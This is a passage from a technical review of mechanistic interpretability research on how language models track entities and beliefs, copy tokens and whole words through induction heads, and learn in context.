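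Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the mechanism in more detail using stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The three models they studied, with 14, 70 and 405 billion weights, got at least 88% of such questions right. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

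They describe a pattern called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "first character". One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some information, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When an attention head at the later token matches pointer to address, it retrieves the payload. (Induction heads also retrieve information from earlier in a text, but they don't need a copy of the reference at both ends.)

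The model answers the beer question with two lookbacks. It marks Bob and the bottle as the first character and first object, and copies both marks to the word "beer", where they form the address. The payload at that address is another mark, "first drink". The question about Bob and the bottle supplies the matching pointer, so the model retrieves "first drink" at the final token. The second lookback uses that mark as its pointer and retrieves the word "beer". In the 70-billion-weight model, which has 80 layers, the second lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

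The main test uses the same logic as the one with the cross. Suppose the right answer is "coffee", the second drink in the original story, and the replacement state comes from another story where the right answer is "tea", the first drink. Patching the final token at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the state held a pointer. Patching after layer 56 produced "tea", so by then the state held the word itself.

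When the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback to add information about her to its record of his beliefs. The team is less sure what the payload is in this case. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) adds an index for the context in which a fact holds, separate from the marks for characters and objects.

The interventions are strong evidence for the pointers, but the team tested only stories with two characters and two objects, and only questions the models answered correctly. A longer list is a harder test, because "first" and "second" are easy to tell apart.

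### Long lists

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on lists of up to 20 groups. Its prompts were designed to separate three ways of retrieving an answer. Suppose the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and has to say what Tim loves. The researchers replace a state inside the model with one from another prompt, where Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann.

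| Kind of retrieval | What the replacement state points to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

Position almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of a long list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups, as if position were encoded only roughly there. Lexical and reflexive retrieval compensated for this. Lexical retrieval mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and reflexive retrieval when it came first. This is because, in "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can store "Tim", but the state at "Tim" can't store the later word "tea".

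Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the answer from group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three kinds of retrieval point to, and the w terms are learned weights. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on the place in the list. Each 1{…} is 1 for the specified group and 0 for all others. The formula matched the behaviour of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

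A version that used position alone, with all its weight on one exact position, scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. With the bell curve and no other mechanism, the score was 0.69 to 0.84, depending on where the answer came in its group. So position still accounts for much of the language model's behavior, but it is less precise than the earlier studies suggested.

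This helps explain the low percentages in the 2024 follow-up tests. In the box task, the object comes before the label, as in "The apple is in Box F", and reflexive retrieval matters most in that order. The position test could not have detected reflexive retrieval because the two prompts had no objects in common, so a pointer to "computer" from one prompt had no target in the other.

With 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups, lexical retrieval weakened and positional information nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may partly explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

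### When the contents change

In all these experiments the facts stayed fixed. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added instructions to the seven-box task to put objects in boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. A person would probably update a mental picture of the boxes after each instruction. The team used linear probes, mainly on CodeLlama-13B, to check whether the models do something similar.

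At the final token, probes correctly identified which box held each mentioned object less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question were almost 90% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. The model did not work through the changes layer by layer, since earlier contents were no easier to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question names a box.

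The failed probes alone don't prove this, but Oh and Demberg (2026) reached the same conclusion by patching in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. They told models to swap the contents of two boxes and then asked about one of them. The models applied the swap when answering, by redirecting attention to the other box's original object, rather than rewriting the contents after the instruction. In a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads.

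Tang and colleagues found that models process putting a new object in a box much like the original statements, using partly different heads but passing on positions in the same form. For removal, the model instead attaches a tag to the removed object, which makes it less likely to name that object later. Probes could read the tag at both the object and the box label, and somewhat better at the label. Erasing it at the label had no effect, but erasing it at the object in early layers made the model likely to name the object again. So the tag that affects the answer is attached to the object, regardless of which box it came from.

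This works in the original dataset, where no object appears in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted it would fail elsewhere and wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object and how often erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected the mistake.

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Corrected, 13B | Corrected, 70B |
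|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it; the question is about the box that does | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the instruction removes one; the question is about the other box | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| One instruction removes a peach and another puts it in a new box; the question is about the new box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

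This study of a model's internals predicted mistakes that existing tests had missed, which is unusual, and the corrections suggest that the tag causes many of them. However, the larger model hardly ever failed when an object came back. If the tag permanently suppressed the object, the model would have failed there too, so the model must have some way of taking the later instruction into account.

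## 2025 to 2026: Separate heads for copying tokens and copying words

In the entity-tracking experiments, the model's last step was to copy a short word such as "apple" from earlier in the prompt. Researchers already knew how a model can copy token by token. Feucht next studied whether it can also copy a multi-token word as a unit.

### The token induction head

Suppose a text has mentioned a waxwing, which the model receives as "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just written "w" again. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to produce "ax". The first, a previous-token head, has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the hidden state at "ax" records that "w" came before. The second, the token induction head, attends from the new "w" to the earlier "ax" because of that record, and raises the probability of "ax" as the next token. Once the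 model has written "ax", the same steps lead to "wing".

This works for any pair of tokens, even meaningless ones. Researchers look for induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice, because only copying can help it predict the second half.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They suggested that the same heads also do "fuzzy" copying, where they find something similar to the current token and promote something similar to what followed it. Such a head could translate a sentence word by word. In the models they studied, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and most of the models' in-context learning appeared during the same period.

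Olsson and colleagues called their evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for the claim about large models. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Much of the later disagreement comes from this difference in definition.

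### Two routes, as in reading

People can read a familiar word by recognising it whole, or sound out an unfamiliar one letter by letter. Psychologists infer that these routes are separate partly from deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury damages the second route. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he could still access a word's meaning but not its spelling. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models have two similar routes for copying. Token induction heads copy individual tokens, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of the whole word.

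To find concept induction heads, they built prompts with two halves. The first half has random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing". The second half repeats the random tokens and ends with "w", the first piece of the word. They also made a corrupted version with different tokens throughout the first half, which leaves the model nothing to copy. They then ran the corrupted prompt but replaced one head's output at the token just before the final "w" with its output from the intact prompt. A head that carried only the next token would help with "w", which the prompt already supplies. If "ax" becomes more likely too, the head has probably carried the whole word. The score for a head h is

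ConceptCopying(h) = (1/|C|) Σ [P(c₂ | h patched) − P(c₂)]

where C is a set of 1,024 multi-token names, c₂ is the second token of each name, and the sum runs over all names in C. In words, the score is the average rise in the probability of a word's second token when the researchers patch in that head's output. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of names and measures the first token to be copied, r₁:

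TokenCopying(h) = (1/|R|) Σ [P(r₁ | h patched) − P(r₁)]

The team tested whether a high concept score just means that a head copies several tokens at a time, whether or not they form a word. They measured how much more likely each head made the second of several random tokens. In all four models, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

The scores are tiny. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b scores 0.0011, about 0.1 percentage points, and the next head scores roughly a tenth as much. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but showing that the heads matter requires experiments on many of them at once.

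The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to the next token, "window", while its concept heads attend to the word's last token, "ane". The token erasure study had suggested that a model assembles a word's meaning at that last token. However, Llama-2-7b's third-ranked token head also attends to "ane", and a few heads in each model seem to do both kinds of copying.

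### Removing one route at a time

In the main test, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list, and the model had to supply the second list's last item. Depending on the version, the second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies of the first. The team ranked the heads by each score and ablated the top ones. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7b.

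| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Removing token heads has the opposite effect from removing concept heads, which would be unexpected if removing concept heads simply damaged the model or if translation were just harder than copying. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because either route can copy them.

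With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. It left out "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. These individual examples fit the dyslexia analogy well, but the team chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, and the other three models' versions of the code were not equivalent to the original.

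The separation is also weaker in some cases. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation, but suggested that the two kinds of head may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads did less damage to translation when each word was a single token, and token heads may be able to help in that case because copying the token also copies the word.

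*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support from novels. The 40 heads whose attention best predicted the next token all attended to what had followed the current token earlier, as a token induction head would. The paper describes this as consistent with the two routes, but the evidence comes from the heads' behaviour, not from removing them.

### The word and the language

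If concept heads carry meaning, their outputs shouldn't depend on the language. To test this, the team recorded the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese translation prompt. The model wrote "child" in Chinese, so the patch changed the word but not the output language.

Function vector heads, which Eric Todd, Bau and colleagues described in 2024, carry information about the task rather than the meaning of a word. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then insert that average into prompts whose example answers have been shuffled, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. When Feucht and colleagues patched such heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated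 the German word into English instead of Russian. To translate a word, a model needs both these heads and concept heads, which carry the word's meaning, and removing either group harms translation.

The two results come from different sets of languages, so they are less symmetrical than they look. Patching function vector heads from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not make the model answer in Italian. Patching concept heads worked least well from French–English into German–Russian, where patching function vector heads worked best. The two groups of heads overlap, since in each Llama model one head ranks first by a large margin on both scores. The experiments show that the groups have different effects, but not that every language pair will separate them cleanly.

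### Arithmetic with meanings

Since concept heads transfer meaning, their weights should show which part of a hidden state encodes it. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used this to revisit the 2013 idea that one can do arithmetic with word vectors. If the vectors represent meaning in a regular way, Athens − Greece + China should be close to Beijing.

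Each attention head has a matrix V that extracts information from a hidden state and a matrix O that converts it into what the head adds elsewhere. The team added up these products for the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

L = Σ O_h V_h

They multiplied each word's hidden state by L, did the arithmetic, and checked whether the nearest word in that task was the right one. It was 80% of the time, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. A matrix built from token heads did better on changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both matrices use all 4,096 dimensions, but the team calls them subspaces because keeping only the 256 strongest did not reduce accuracy on the tasks they checked.

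The method fails on some tasks for simple mathematical reasons. It can't work for opposites, because "possible" − "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" − "possible". Matching words to their first letters is also a poor fit, because many words share a letter. Other relations, such as which state a national park is in, may be too complex for the hidden state of a single word to encode. It is harder to explain why the method did worse on present participles than on capital cities, or why neither matrix beat one built from all the attention heads for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. The results come from a single model, and choosing among the words in one task is much easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary.

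### Does in-context learning depend on copying?

The dual-route results support part of the 2022 proposal, since concept heads do a kind of fuzzy copying. But Olsson and colleagues had expected the same heads to do both exact and fuzzy copying, and the Llama models mostly use different heads for the two.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, challenged the broader claim. They compared token induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Removing either group reduced few-shot accuracy. Because some heads score highly on both measures, they repeated the test but kept the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it severely.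 On the 2022 measure, which compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models, though the gap shrank with model size.

Induction heads may still be essential during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and that the reverse never happened. They speculated that learning to copy helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Removing heads from a fully trained model can't test that idea.

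Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a paper from Bau's lab that appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2026, therefore changed the training. Their method, Hapax, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but training ignores its prediction of any token that an induction head could have copied. Formally, the ignored positions are

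M = {j : (x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j) for some i < j}

If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and each name is one token, a second "Harry" still counts toward the training loss, but the "Potter" after it does not. Removing the reward for copying in this way worked better than the team's first attempt. They had penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, but the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position.

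They trained two models with a billion weights each on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which ignored 31.7% of the tokens. By the end of training, Hapax had cut accuracy at repeating random tokens by 66%. Less training signal alone doesn't explain this drop. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated sequences with 93.7% accuracy, and a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%. The Hapax model reached only 13.3%. Hapax also reduced accuracy on tasks whose answer is in the prompt, such as picking the first of five items, where accuracy fell from 95.6% to 17.1%.

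The more important test used 34 tasks where the model has to produce an answer instead of copying it, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of other countries. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear among the five examples by chance, so the team also ran a version that excluded it. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Kind of task | Normal | Hapax | Normal, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
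|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Hapax nearly matches normal training in the first version and clearly beats it in the second. But the first version favors models that copy answers from the examples, while the second puts them at a disadvantage by leaving the correct answer out of the examples. If the right label for a film review is "positive", all five examples are labeled "negative". The normal model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, which probably reflects its habit of copying more than its grasp of sentiment. The fairest comparison is on word forms and translation,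 where leaving the answer out made almost no difference. Hapax did better on both tasks, although translation accuracy was very low for both models.

The Hapax model also never went through the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues described. Only one of its 128 heads developed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the normal model, yet concept heads and function vector heads still formed. Its few-shot ability appeared at about the same point in training, but its score on Olsson and colleagues' 2022 measure got worse. When Şahin and colleagues restricted that measure to tokens that copying couldn't predict, the normal model's sudden improvement disappeared, which suggests that the measure mainly tracked copying.

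This is good evidence against the idea that few-shot learning can develop only after a burst of induction heads, and it fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function vector heads matter more in finished models. It doesn't rule out their speculation entirely, because Hapax weakened copying without eliminating it, and a little copying may be enough. A stricter version of Hapax that also ignored near-copies, such as the same word with and without a space before it, cut random repetition by 89%. Its average accuracy was only 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. But it ignored more than half of the training tokens, including many unrelated to copying, so the cause of the drop in accuracy is unclear.

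Sabry and Belz ran roughly the opposite experiment in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025). They added short repeated sequences to the training text of models with up to a billion weights. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot accuracy did not reliably improve. Removing the strongest induction heads still hurt performance more than removing random ones, which may partly reflect the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads.

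The main Hapax comparison uses one training run per method. Şahin and colleagues repeated it with two other random seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, and saw the same overall pattern. In a single comparison of larger models, with 2.8 billion weights, Hapax scored 25.2% and the other model 23.0%. With the answer kept out of the prompt, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one run. However, these models get only about a fifth of simple word tasks right, so the comparisons don't establish whether much larger models need copying to learn harder tasks from a prompt.
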